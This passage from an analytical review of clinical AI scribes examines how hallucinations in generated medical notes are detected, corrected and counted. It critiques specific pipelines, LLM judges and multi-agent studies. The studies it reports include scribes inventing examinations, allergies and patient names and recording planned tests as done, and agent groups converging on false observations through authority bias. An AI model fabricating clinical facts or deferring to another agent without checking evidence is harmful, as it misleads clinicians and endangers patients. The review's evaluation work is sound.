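If the system in the first row deletes every sentence it flags, the share of bad sentences falls from 1.5% to 0.16%, an excellent result by the measure most studies report. But it also deletes 49 true sentences. The 1,000 sentences make up 40 notes of 25 sentences each, so this is more than one true sentence per note. Some of these will be repetitions or trivial remarks, but others will be allergies or doses that the notes now omit.

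Catching every unsupported sentence (100% sensitivity) would raise the share of correct flags only to 23%. Keeping sensitivity at the original 90% but raising specificity to 99.5% would raise it to 73%. A developer who wants to delete flagged text automatically therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, measured on notes with a realistic number of errors.

If the detector flags a true sentence by mistake, deletion removes it, but a model asked to rewrite the sentence using the evidence can leave it unchanged. Rewriting can also introduce a new error, which deletion rarely does.

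### Repeated checking and rewriting in AgenticSum

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) repeats the detection and correction steps. It first shortens the source to the sentences it scores as most important, and a language model writes a draft from them. For each sentence of the draft, a detector measures how much of the model's attention went to the source rather than to the text already written, and asks a model whether the full source explicitly supports the sentence. Another step rewrites the sentences that fail either check. A supervisor stops the loop when the average attention score stabilizes, when no new sentences fail, or after a fixed number of rounds.

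In one published example of an error the detector can catch, the source says that a patient was well until 10 days ago, but the summary describes a "10-year-old male". The detector's prompt also forbids inference, and its sample answer rejects "history of diabetes" because the document does not mention diabetes explicitly. The detector would presumably reject the diabetes line in the constructed visit too.

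One weakness of the design is that the rewriting step receives only the shortened source. If the shortening step dropped the sentence that gives the correct dose, the detector can find the error, but the rewriting step lacks the information to correct it. The published formula for choosing sentences is also puzzling, because it averages attention weights that normally add up to 1 for each word. As printed, it would give every sentence the same score, so the software presumably does something different.

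An LLM judge rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (major). AgenticSum scored 1.88 on hospital notes, compared with 2.11 for the plain model. On summaries from a set of 1,473 doctor-patient conversations, AgenticSum scored 2.08 and the plain model 2.20. This second difference is small, and AgenticSum's scores on the conversations varied widely.

Human raters reported a much larger improvement. Twenty-three people compared a plain draft with the AgenticSum version for each of three hospital cases. Average severity on a similar five-point scale fell from 3.7–4.1 to about 2. But all three drafts were known to contain hallucinations, so the result shows that the system can repair a bad draft but doesn't show how it affects a typical one. Only four raters listed a medical degree such as an MBBS, though some of another four with doctorates may also have been physicians.

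The test that adds the stages one by one measured only similarity to reference summaries. On the conversations, ROUGE-L fell from 12.5 to 10.7 when the system shortened the source, rose to 11.2 with the rewriting step, and reached 25.0 with the supervisor, which only controls when the process stops. Piya and Beheshti do not explain how a stopping rule could more than double the score. The test therefore provides little evidence about which stage reduces hallucination, or whether a model can reliably repair its own errors.

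### What TORTUS and Abridge report

TORTUS calls its correction stage The Shell. Automatic checks find unsupported passages, the system deletes or edits them, and the same checks then test the result. The fastest mode only deletes, another edits up to a fixed number of errors per note, and the slowest makes the most elaborate corrections. The company ran the stage on real consultations without changing the notes that clinicians received.

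It reports three main results, each a share of something different.

| Result | Share of what |
| --- | --- |
| 92.7% removed | 193,410 hallucinations that the company's own detector found |
| 81% fully cleared | More than 150,000 consultations in which the detector found at least one |
| Hallucination-free notes up from 34% to 86% | Apparently all notes, including those with no detected errors |

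The last two results are consistent. If 66% of notes had errors and 81% of those were cleared, about 87% of all notes would be free of errors. The first two results are inconsistent, because if 19% of 150,000 consultations still had an unsupported claim, at least 28,500 claims must have remained, but 7.3% of 193,410 is only about 14,100. The company must have counted claims or consultations differently for the two figures, and it does not say how.

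A larger problem is that the same detector is used both to find the errors and to measure whether they were fixed. If it wrongly flags a true sentence and the system deletes that sentence, the deletion counts as a hallucination removed. Many false alarms may also have contributed to the starting figure of 34%. A detector with 95% specificity that checked completely accurate notes of 21 sentences would pass only 0.95^21, or 34%, of them. A modest false-alarm rate could therefore produce the same figure, although this does not show that the real notes were accurate. The company reports no check of the corrections by doctors and no count of the true findings that the corrections removed.

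TORTUS also compared products on 50 general practice consultations. It found that 86% of its own notes were free of hallucinations, compared with 74% for Tandem, 66% for Heidi and 36% for Nabla. The difference from Tandem is six notes, which could easily be due to chance. If TORTUS scored all four products with the same checks that The Shell uses to correct notes, the comparison favoured its own product.

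Abridge separates detecting unsupported claims from deciding what to do about them. Its detector, a language model trained on more than 50,000 examples, classifies each claim as directly supported, a reasonable inference, a questionable inference, unmentioned or contradicted, and explains why. The company also rates how much harm an unsupported claim could do. Its guidelines can therefore treat "diabetes" inferred from metformin and HbA1c differently from an invented diagnosis, a distinction that AgenticSum's prompt does not allow.

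A second system reads the detector's reasoning and corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. Dismissing false alarms could help considerably when errors are rare. Suppose the second system dismisses 80% of the false alarms in the earlier example and 5% of the correct flags. About 10 false alarms and 13 correct flags would remain, raising the share of correct flags from 22% to 57%. The gain would be smaller if the second system tended to accept the detector's mistaken explanations.

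Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, while GPT-4o caught 82%. The benchmark includes claims altered to make them unsupported, so the 97% sensitivity was measured at least partly on planted errors. Abridge gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a detector that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of unsupported claims. The company also doesn't report how often the corrections are right.

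### Judges that overlook omissions

Checking the note again after a deletion may not reveal that true information was removed. Fox and colleagues tested how well LLM judges notice missing information. They repaired clinicians' notes until each agreed with a list of facts from its transcript. They then made flawed copies with a single change each, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

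Each judge scored the intact note and the flawed copy. The paired score in the table is the share of pairs in which the flawed copy scored lower, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The last two columns show how the judges did with one note at a time, as they would have to in practice.

| Judge | Paired score, added or altered fact | Paired score, missing fact | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
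| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple yes/no question about support | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Best of eight single-question designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that checks a list of facts | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks facts | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Omissions are harder for a judge to detect than false statements because they leave no text in the note to check against the transcript. Telling the judge to look for missing information as well mainly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. One yes/no design with that instruction flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones.

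The better methods start from the transcript rather than the note. The pipeline lists the important facts from the transcript without access to the note, grades how serious it would be to omit each one, then checks the note for each fact and flags it if a critical one is missing. The long prompt, written by software that automatically rewrites prompts, follows much the same procedure in a single call. It worked well only when the model could reason before answering.

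The list helps, but it is not enough on its own. On 151 of these pairs, giving an ordinary judge the list raised its paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. A pipeline that judged each fact separately scored 0.79.

The pipeline scores low on added or altered facts because an invented drug doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it has to run alongside a hallucination detector. The pipeline costs about $0.45 a note, ten times as much as the long prompt, but it identifies which fact is missing, while the long prompt gives only a score.

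Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper place but still appears elsewhere, for example when the examination section leaves out a finding that the assessment refers to. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind.

Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI evaluation company Composo, also tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those in which reviewers found no error. The long prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed. Even so, a threshold set on carefully repaired notes did not carry over to real ones. With a stricter threshold chosen on the real notes, the long prompt flagged 32% of those with an omission and 5% of the others.

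## An experiment on whether several cooperating models hallucinate less (2026)

The correction stages in the previous section start from a single draft. In another design, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and merge them, in the hope that the others will catch one model's mistake. Jang, Joshi and Yu tested this design with four models in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026). Where collaboration had a clear effect, it reduced hallucination for one model and increased it for the other three.

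### One model or several copies of it

The researchers compared a single model with three arrangements of agents, where an agent is a model call with its own role:

- **Single model.** One call answers the question and explains the answer.
- **Panel.** A diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately. A moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them reached.
- **Debate.** Three agents with equal roles answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. Another call merges their final positions.
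- **Hierarchy.** Three agents propose answers, three more read all the proposals and write improved ones, and a final call merges those.

The same model plays every role in an arrangement, so the "pharmacist" differs from the "diagnostician" only in its instructions. The last call, the aggregator, receives the original question and source document along with the earlier answers. The writer in MEDSUM-ENT also had access to the source, but the writer in CREOLA's version 5 did not.

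The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Jang and colleagues switched off their reasoning modes.

### Exam cases and hospital records

Each system worked through three tasks of 200 items.

| Task | What the system does | Errors counted in its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedExpQA | Answers exam questions about written cases | Claims that medical references refute (factual contradictions) or can neither confirm nor refute (fabrications) |
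| EHRNoteQA | Answers questions about a patient's discharge notes | Claims that contradict the notes or each other |
| Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI | Marks unsupported passages in a discharge summary and gives reasons | Claims that contradict the hospital record or each other |

The third task uses the 200 summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues had annotated.

None of these sources is a conversation, and the scored text explains an answer instead of recording a visit, so the error rates are weak evidence about AI scribes. The findings on how a model decides what to keep from a source and several drafts are more likely to apply, because a note-writing pipeline with a merging or revision stage includes the same step.

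An LLM judge split each explanation into single claims and checked them. A rate of 0.15 means an average of 15% of the claims in an explanation were hallucinated. In the two tasks with hospital records, a claim counts as hallucinated only if it contradicts the source or another claim. An examination that the record never mentions would not count, so these tasks come closer to measuring distortion than invention.

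Two of the researchers also labelled a sample by hand. They agreed on only 64% of the individual claims, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but comparisons between arrangements are safer because the same judge scored them all.

### Better answers, but not fewer false statements

Three arrangements, four models and three tasks give 36 comparisons between collaboration and a single model. The 95% confidence interval for the change in hallucination excluded zero in 12 of them. Four were decreases, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, spread over the other three models. If collaboration had no effect, about two intervals would exclude zero by chance. Twelve is well above that, although the comparisons are not independent, because the three arrangements share a baseline for each model and task.

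| Model | Single-model rate, exam questions | Average change with collaboration, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.153 | −0.011 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 0.203 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3-32B | about 0.23 | +0.013 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.297 | +0.017 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the arrangement. On the exam questions, the single-model rates of GPT-5.4-mini and Llama differed by 0.144, and no arrangement moved either model more than 0.053 from its single-model rate. *Position* (2026), an essay on groups of AI agents, argues instead that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on model scale. It reports that groups of large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost no errors.

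Collaboration improved the task score in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and a group got the best score on each task. The 23 improvements are fairly weak evidence, since 36 coin tosses would give at least 23 heads about 7% of the time. DeepSeek's best exam score rose from 0.875 to 0.895, or four more correct answers out of 200.

Models with higher scores hallucinated less, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97. Within a single model, however, the correlation across the four systems ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, depending on the model. A correlation based on four points is unstable, but these results don't suggest that a developer can infer fewer hallucinations from better answers.

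### Why extra copies add little

The panel's two-out-of-three rule should remove isolated mistakes. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance (p = 0.2) of making a particular false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them make it is

3p² − 2p³ = 0.12 − 0.016 = 10.4%

But copies of one model have learned the same associations and tend to make the same plausible mistakes. If they were always wrong together, the chance would stay at 20%. The moderator also writes its own explanation, which can include claims that no specialist made.

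Using a panel reduced DeepSeek's factual contradictions from 0.056 to 0.049 but increased its fabrications from 0.147 to 0.174. Some of the additional "fabrications" may be true, because the label covers any claim that the references could neither confirm nor refute.

Jang and colleagues also enlarged each arrangement from three agents to seven, using GPT-5.4-mini and Llama on two tasks. The average rate rose by 0.005 on the exam questions and fell by 0.002 on the discharge notes. Only one of the 12 changes was distinguishable from zero.

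### Changing only the last model

In the most informative test, the researchers saved everything the first six agents in the hierarchy had written and gave it to different final models, so that only the aggregator changed. The table shows the rate of factual contradictions on the exam questions.

| Earlier answers from | GPT-5.4-mini last | DeepSeek last | Qwen last | Llama last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
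| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.111 | 0.148 |

When the last model merged Llama's earlier answers, using GPT-5.4-mini instead of Llama in that position cut the hallucination rate from 0.148 to 0.044. The reverse combination did just as well, with Llama's rate falling from 0.140 when it worked alone to 0.031 when it merged answers from GPT-5.4-mini. The rate stayed low with GPT-5.4-mini in either position and was high only when both positions had weaker models.

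In the earlier two-stage formula, a strong last model keeps both s (the chance that a false finding survives) and g (the number of new false findings) low, so errors in its input do little damage. Llama, by contrast, did well when its input, GPT-5.4-mini's answers, contained few errors to remove. It must have added few errors of its own, presumably because it had good text to copy. So g depends on the input as well as the model, and an oracle input would make Llama look like a much safer final stage than it is when it follows other copies of itself.

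GPT-5.4-mini may have succeeded with Llama's answers by largely ignoring them. Its rate of 0.044 was almost the same as the 0.042 it achieved alone, so the six Llama calls brought no measurable benefit. As the aggregator, it could ignore bad input because it had the original question.

A better model in the last position did not always correct the earlier models' errors. On the task of marking unsupported passages, the rate of claims contradicting the record was 0.363 when Llama filled every position. Using GPT-5.4-mini in the last position lowered the rate to 0.125, but DeepSeek lowered it only to 0.231 and Qwen only to 0.320.

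### Staged systems that did reduce hallucination

A study of stroke care found a more favourable result, which a strong model early in the chain may explain. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise each written case. A second stage then followed four diagnostic steps from guidelines and chose among four treatment categories. Across the models they tested, the average share of cases with a hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%.

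DeepSeek-R1, the best-performing model in the retrospective tests, wrote the summaries, so weaker models received its text instead of the raw case. The guideline steps and fixed categories may also have limited what the models could invent. The result shows that the whole setup helped, but not that dividing the work was the reason.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also measured a decrease, this time on general knowledge questions. Each model in a chain received the question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. They call the ratio of the last score to the first, 0.64, the amplification factor, and a value below 1 means errors shrank along the chain. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score partly measures how closely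 claims resemble a list of reference facts, so later answers could lower it by becoming more conventional.

There is also a theoretical limit to what intermediate text can contribute. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for the full context and M for the messages that agents produce from C. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

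I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Applied to a consultation, it means that a fact list made from the transcript cannot contain more information about the visit than the transcript does.

The inequality describes an ideal reader, but real models overlook details in long texts, so an intermediate stage can still help. When Tran and Kiela gave single models and groups equal reasoning budgets, the single models did as well or better at every budget except the smallest. Jang and colleagues did not equalise computation. Their hierarchy used seven calls and the single model used one, so the increases in hallucination occurred despite the extra computation.

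### Finding an error and fixing it

Every arrangement depends on a model revising text that another copy of it wrote. To test revision separately, Jang and colleagues showed each model the false claims the judge had found in its single-model explanations and had it answer again. For the exam questions, when a claim contradicted a passage, they also showed the model that passage.

| Change after seeing the errors | Factual contradictions | Fabrications | Contradictions of the record |
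| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −53% | −33% | −22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −31% | −16% | −27% |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | 0%* | −4%* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10%* | +8%* | +6%* |

An asterisk marks a change that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The procedure is biased towards showing improvement. It reran only answers that contained errors, and some of those errors would probably have disappeared in any second attempt. Answers without errors were not rerun, so they could not get worse. The 53% is therefore likely to be somewhat too high. Llama's failure to improve is stronger evidence because it occurred despite this bias.

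Llama could remove particular errors when shown them. On the discharge notes, the researchers showed it 17 pairs of claims that contradicted each other, and its new answers to those questions contained only six such pairs. But it also had to redo its answers to other questions because of different errors, and those new answers introduced 19 more contradictory pairs. The total rose from 17 to 25 because the high g in the formula outweighed the low s.

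The models that gained most from seeing their errors were also the ones that collaboration helped most or harmed least. All four models rank in the same order in both experiments, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This suggests the two effects may be related, but collaboration also requires a model to find the errors, and the researchers had already found them in the experiment that showed models their errors.

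Models can be much better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had models look for the first mistake in worked solutions to logic, sorting and arithmetic problems. GPT-4 did best but gave the right location only 53% of the time, even though human annotators almost always agreed on it. When a model was given the location, its corrections fixed many wrong answers and made few right ones wrong. Checking each step separately made the models more likely to report a mistake in a correct solution, since every check was another chance for a false alarm.

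Those models are long out of date, but newer work still separates the two abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its own errors and a Claude model only 10%, so the ability to notice errors does not simply grow with general ability. Knowing where an error is is not always enough to correct it, either. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when the errors were also marked.

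Correcting a note should often be easier than correcting a failed calculation, because the transcript contains the right answer. The harder part is then finding the error, which an external checker can do.

### Agreement without a second look at the evidence

Disagreement is the main clue to an error in a group of models, and it is missing when every agent accepts a false observation. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 14,400 runs of six published systems whose agents discuss medical questions. The questions came from exams, research abstracts and medical images.

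An automatic auditor found unsupported observations in 16.6% of the cases. They usually appeared when an agent first read the case, and often persisted. In one run, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. In 98.4% of cases, the auditor found that agents repeated their initial views in the discussion instead of re-examining the evidence.

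Agreement on an answer could also hide disagreement about the reasons. Three agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in lymph nodes, and the agent that merged their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

The auditor also looked for "authority bias", where the merging agent accepts a view because of the speaker's role, such as radiologist, without checking the case. This occurred in 35% of first merging steps, 63% of second and 69% of third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias strengthens over the rounds. Part of the rise may instead come from which cases reach the later rounds. Several of the systems stop once the agents agree, so the cases that reach a third round are the most disputed, and a merging agent has more occasion to take sides in them.

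The percentages are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the auditor's positive findings and rejected 48. The auditor did worse than average on unsupported observations, about which the experts often disagreed with each other.

### Replacing one stage at a time

In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each stage contributes to wrong answers on 7,031 questions about medical images. A final error rate or a count of failures doesn't show this. A model first describes the image, then recalls relevant medical knowledge, and then combines the two into an answer. The researchers replaced the description, the knowledge or both with reference versions and had the model continue from there. This extends the oracle test from the Cluster2Sent study to more than one stage.

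The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the four sets of questions.

| Replaced stage | VQA-RAD (radiology images) | MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image description | +15.5 | +13.8 |
| Medical knowledge | +4.6 | +33.4 |
| Both | +20.0 | +43.4 |

The same models failed mainly at describing the image in one set and at recalling knowledge in the other. The source of errors therefore depends on the material as well as the system, and the weak stage found in a test on short, simple consultations may differ from the one found on long ones.

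Averages also hide cases where added information made a right answer wrong. On MedXpertQA, a reference image description corrected 42% of the wrong answers but made 22% of the right ones wrong. Reference knowledge corrected 64% of the wrong answers and made 10% of the right ones wrong.

The gains probably overstate how much an ordinary correction would help. Another model wrote the reference versions, and Yang and colleagues kept only those that led to the correct answer, so a reference version may nearly reveal the answer.

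The same method would suit a note-writing pipeline. A developer could replace the machine transcript with a corrected one, then replace the fact list with one checked by clinicians, and count the false findings in the finished note after each change.

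## A count of errors in three commercial scribes, and how the review standard changes it (2026)

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of a false finding changes the number counted in finished notes. They ran the same consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. When they had a model review a sample of these notes again under a different instruction, the share with an error rose from 28% to 97%.

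### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

The team used 142 consultations: 57 from PriMock57, 45 from ACI-Bench and 40 that it wrote itself. It calls the products Scribes A, B and C without identifying them. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio. Scribe A was given the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, in different templates. That gave 565 notes, most of them from August 2026.

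Language models did the counting:

1. **Search.** Claude Opus 5 went through each note twelve times. Eleven of the searches looked for one kind of error each, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. **Filter.** The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. **Review.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. Both upheld 423.
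4. **Tiebreak.** GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which the two disagreed and upheld 195.

The panel of models upheld 618 reports, some of them duplicates, because several searches can report the same error. When a model grouped the reports that a single correction would fix, it counted about 265 errors, while a cruder grouping by similar descriptions gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates do not affect the main result, which is that 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one error.

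About 29% of the reports concern added content (roughly, inventions) and 33% concern wrong content (roughly, distortions). Another 23% concern omissions, so the 31.3% figure is not a hallucination rate.

Two clinicians checked samples of suspected errors without knowing the panel's decisions. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 reports that the panel had upheld, and a clinician outside the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also contained 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. Together they accepted 45 of 46 items, which suggests that few of the 618 reports are false, but clinicians who tend to accept whatever someone flags would have given similar answers.

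The count leaves out errors that none of the searches found, and nobody has estimated how many there are. The researchers work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools and so benefits if buyers want more evaluation. They published their prompts and all 618 reports but withheld the scribes' notes because the products' terms restrict republication.

### What the scribes got wrong

The team grouped the reports by how similar their descriptions were. The table shows seven of the 17 groups, with the number of distinct errors where the team estimated it.

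| Kind of error | Reports | Distinct errors (approx.) | Consultations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergies or medication wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis that the clinician stated is missing | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| History written as a physical examination | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Planned tests written as done | 32 | – | 11 |
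| Retracted splint written as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 |

In one telephone consultation, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but cannot. Scribe C's note nevertheless has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. Between them, Scribes B and C produced examinations of this kind in ten consultations. Unsupported content also appeared in the Objective section in earlier tests, and the telephone notes show that products on sale in 2026 can still record findings there that nobody observed.

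Another patient has chest pain, and the answer about allergies is inaudible on the recording. Scribe B's note records a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a colleague who relied on this note might withhold it.

Other errors look like misheard words that a later stage did not correct. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. A home temperature reading of 37°C appeared among the vital signs as 13.7°C. One patient's name was inaudible, and the note had "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, in its place. All three errors come from Scribe C, which worked from audio, but the team examined only finished notes, so it could not tell which stage caused them.

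All three scribes recorded plans as completed actions. In one consultation, the clinician still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) with reception, but the note lists it as done by the clinic that day. In another, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note lists both as prescribed. These two kinds of error account for 46 reports, 44 of which were rated critical on a written severity scale, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or safety.

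The splint error involves a mid-sentence correction. A clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then says, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." Scribe A's note has "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar error with the same consultation. One conversation is not enough to tell how common this is, but it illustrates a risk for any pipeline that extracts facts from short passages. If a stage lists the splint before it reaches the correction, it passes on a false fact based on words the clinician did say.

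### What the missing patient record adds to the rate

None of the scribes received a patient record. In many clinics the record would supply the patient's name and sex, so the team also calculated the rates excluding invented identities, and then excluding invented dates as well.

| Notes with at least one error | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All errors | 21.3% | 40.4% | 42.3% | 31.3% |
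| Without invented identities | 18.4% | 33.3% | 38.7% | 27.3% |
| Without invented identities or dates | 18.4% | 31.9% | 30.3% | 24.8% |

The two groups account for 22% of the reports, but removing them leaves only 37 of the 177 notes with no reported errors.

The case for excluding dates is weaker than the table suggests, though for a different reason than the case for excluding names. A patient says the pain "started yesterday", and the note gives 9 August 2026, the day before the team ran the recording. In a real visit, a scribe may know the date and could convert "yesterday" correctly. An invented name can't be explained this way. Even if a record would prevent both kinds of error, 24.8% does not predict how scribes that have one would perform. The record might also prevent other errors, or introduce new ones if its entries are out of date.

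The choice of consultations also affects the overall rate. Errors appeared in 18.3% of the notes on the 30 scenarios in which the team had planted traps, compared with 43.4% of the notes on PriMock57, even though the traps could have inflated the count. Leaving out everything the team wrote would raise the overall rate to 36.8%. Scribe A's double output also lowers the overall rate, because half of the notes come from the product with the lowest rate. A simple average of the three products would be 34.7%.

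Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, and their figures support that decision because Scribe C has the highest rate in the first row of the table and Scribe B has the highest in the last. Scribe A did not have to recognise speech, which could explain its low rate if recognition errors carry over into notes, but its software and templates also differ from the others'. Running each product on both audio and transcripts, where the product allows it, would separate these explanations.

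All 53 reports of a missing diagnosis concern Scribe A's notes, and they make up 41% of its total. In one case, the clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note includes the resulting advice but no diagnosis.

### The same suspected errors under two instructions

For the second experiment, the team drew 115 of the 565 notes, with 1,295 suspected errors that had passed the importance filter. Claude Opus 5 had already reviewed these suspected errors under the panel's strict instruction, and it now reviewed them again with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction.

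Under the strict instruction, the model must reject a suspected error if the text is a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention or a justified clinical inference, if the error is clinically unimportant, or if there is doubt. Under the lenient one, it must decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before it enters the record, even if the fault is minor or arguable.

A "strict" reviewer here demands strong proof of an error, and so finds fewer errors. CREOLA's doctors were instead strict with the scribe, which leads reviewers to find more.

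| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share upheld by 70 percentage points. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5's strict review raised it by only one point, which could be due to chance. If the team had relied on GPT-5.5 alone, it would have reported errors in about twice as many of the sampled notes.

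The lenient review kept all 134 reports that the panel had upheld and added 889. Both reviews therefore upheld the most clear-cut errors and differed only in how many less clear-cut reports they upheld. The average note had 1.2 upheld reports under the panel and 8.9 under lenient review.

Two limitations of the experiment affect how to read the 79.0%. First, the instructions differ in the excuses they allow, how important an error must be, and what to do when unsure, and the results do not show which difference matters most. Second, Claude Opus 5 had proposed the 1,295 suspected errors and rated them important, so it was quite likely to uphold them under a lenient rule. Another model, or a person, might have upheld fewer.

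Fox and colleagues do not treat either rate as the true one. Both clinicians accepted every rejected item they saw, which suggests that ordinary medical judgement is more lenient than the panel's. But all 13 of those items came from the rejected errors that the panel had rated important, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of minor ones.

### Which errors survive strict review

Over the whole census, the panel upheld 10.5% of the suspected errors it reviewed, but the share varied sevenfold between kinds.

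| Suspected error | Reviewed | Upheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Denial written as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| History written as an examination | 225 | 8.0% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
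| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

The kinds of error at the top are easy to check against the transcript. If the clinician said 500 mg and the note has 50 mg, a reviewer cannot defend the note. The kinds at the bottom are more open to argument, because a reviewer can maintain that a missing detail did not matter, or that "ECG today" is shorthand for ordering the test. The review instruction made a large difference for text under the wrong heading. In the sample, strict review upheld 4.3% of these suspected errors and lenient review upheld 88.5%.

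The searches may explain part of the pattern. If a search produces many weak suspicions, a low share of them will be upheld under any rule. The team does not report how many of each kind the importance filter removed.

As the order in the table shows, a strict panel counts inventions as errors more readily than several common distortions, so strict review favours a system that mostly distorts. In the 2021 example of the patient with a cold, the single-stage model mostly invented findings, while the two pipelines mostly distorted things people had said. A strict panel reviewing the same three summaries would probably have made the pipelines look better than a lenient reviewer would.

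### When is an inference a hallucination?

Under the strict instruction, justified clinical inferences do not count as errors. Researchers at Augnito, a clinical documentation company, had examined the effect of a similar rule in April 2026. In their paper, *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts, and an LLM judge checked them under two sets of criteria.

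The first judge marked a claim as hallucinated if the conversation did not state it directly. The second accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the first judge and 9.1% under the second. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

The researchers sort claims into tiers. The examples below come from their main case, a patient with burning stomach pain who takes ibuprofen every day.

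| Tier | In the conversation | Claim | First judge | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Direct statement | Penicillin caused a rash | Penicillin allergy | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after eating and at night | Postprandial and nocturnal pain | Flags | Accepts |
| 2b. Drug name | Takes Zestril | Takes lisinopril, the same drug | Flags | Accepts |
| 3. Inference | The pain, the ibuprofen, and a test for bacteria that cause ulcers | Peptic ulcer disease | Flags | Accepts |
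| 4. Overreach | Nothing on the subject | Family history of colorectal cancer | Flags | Flags |
| 5. Contradiction | Allergic to penicillin only | Allergic to sulfonamides | Flags | Flags |

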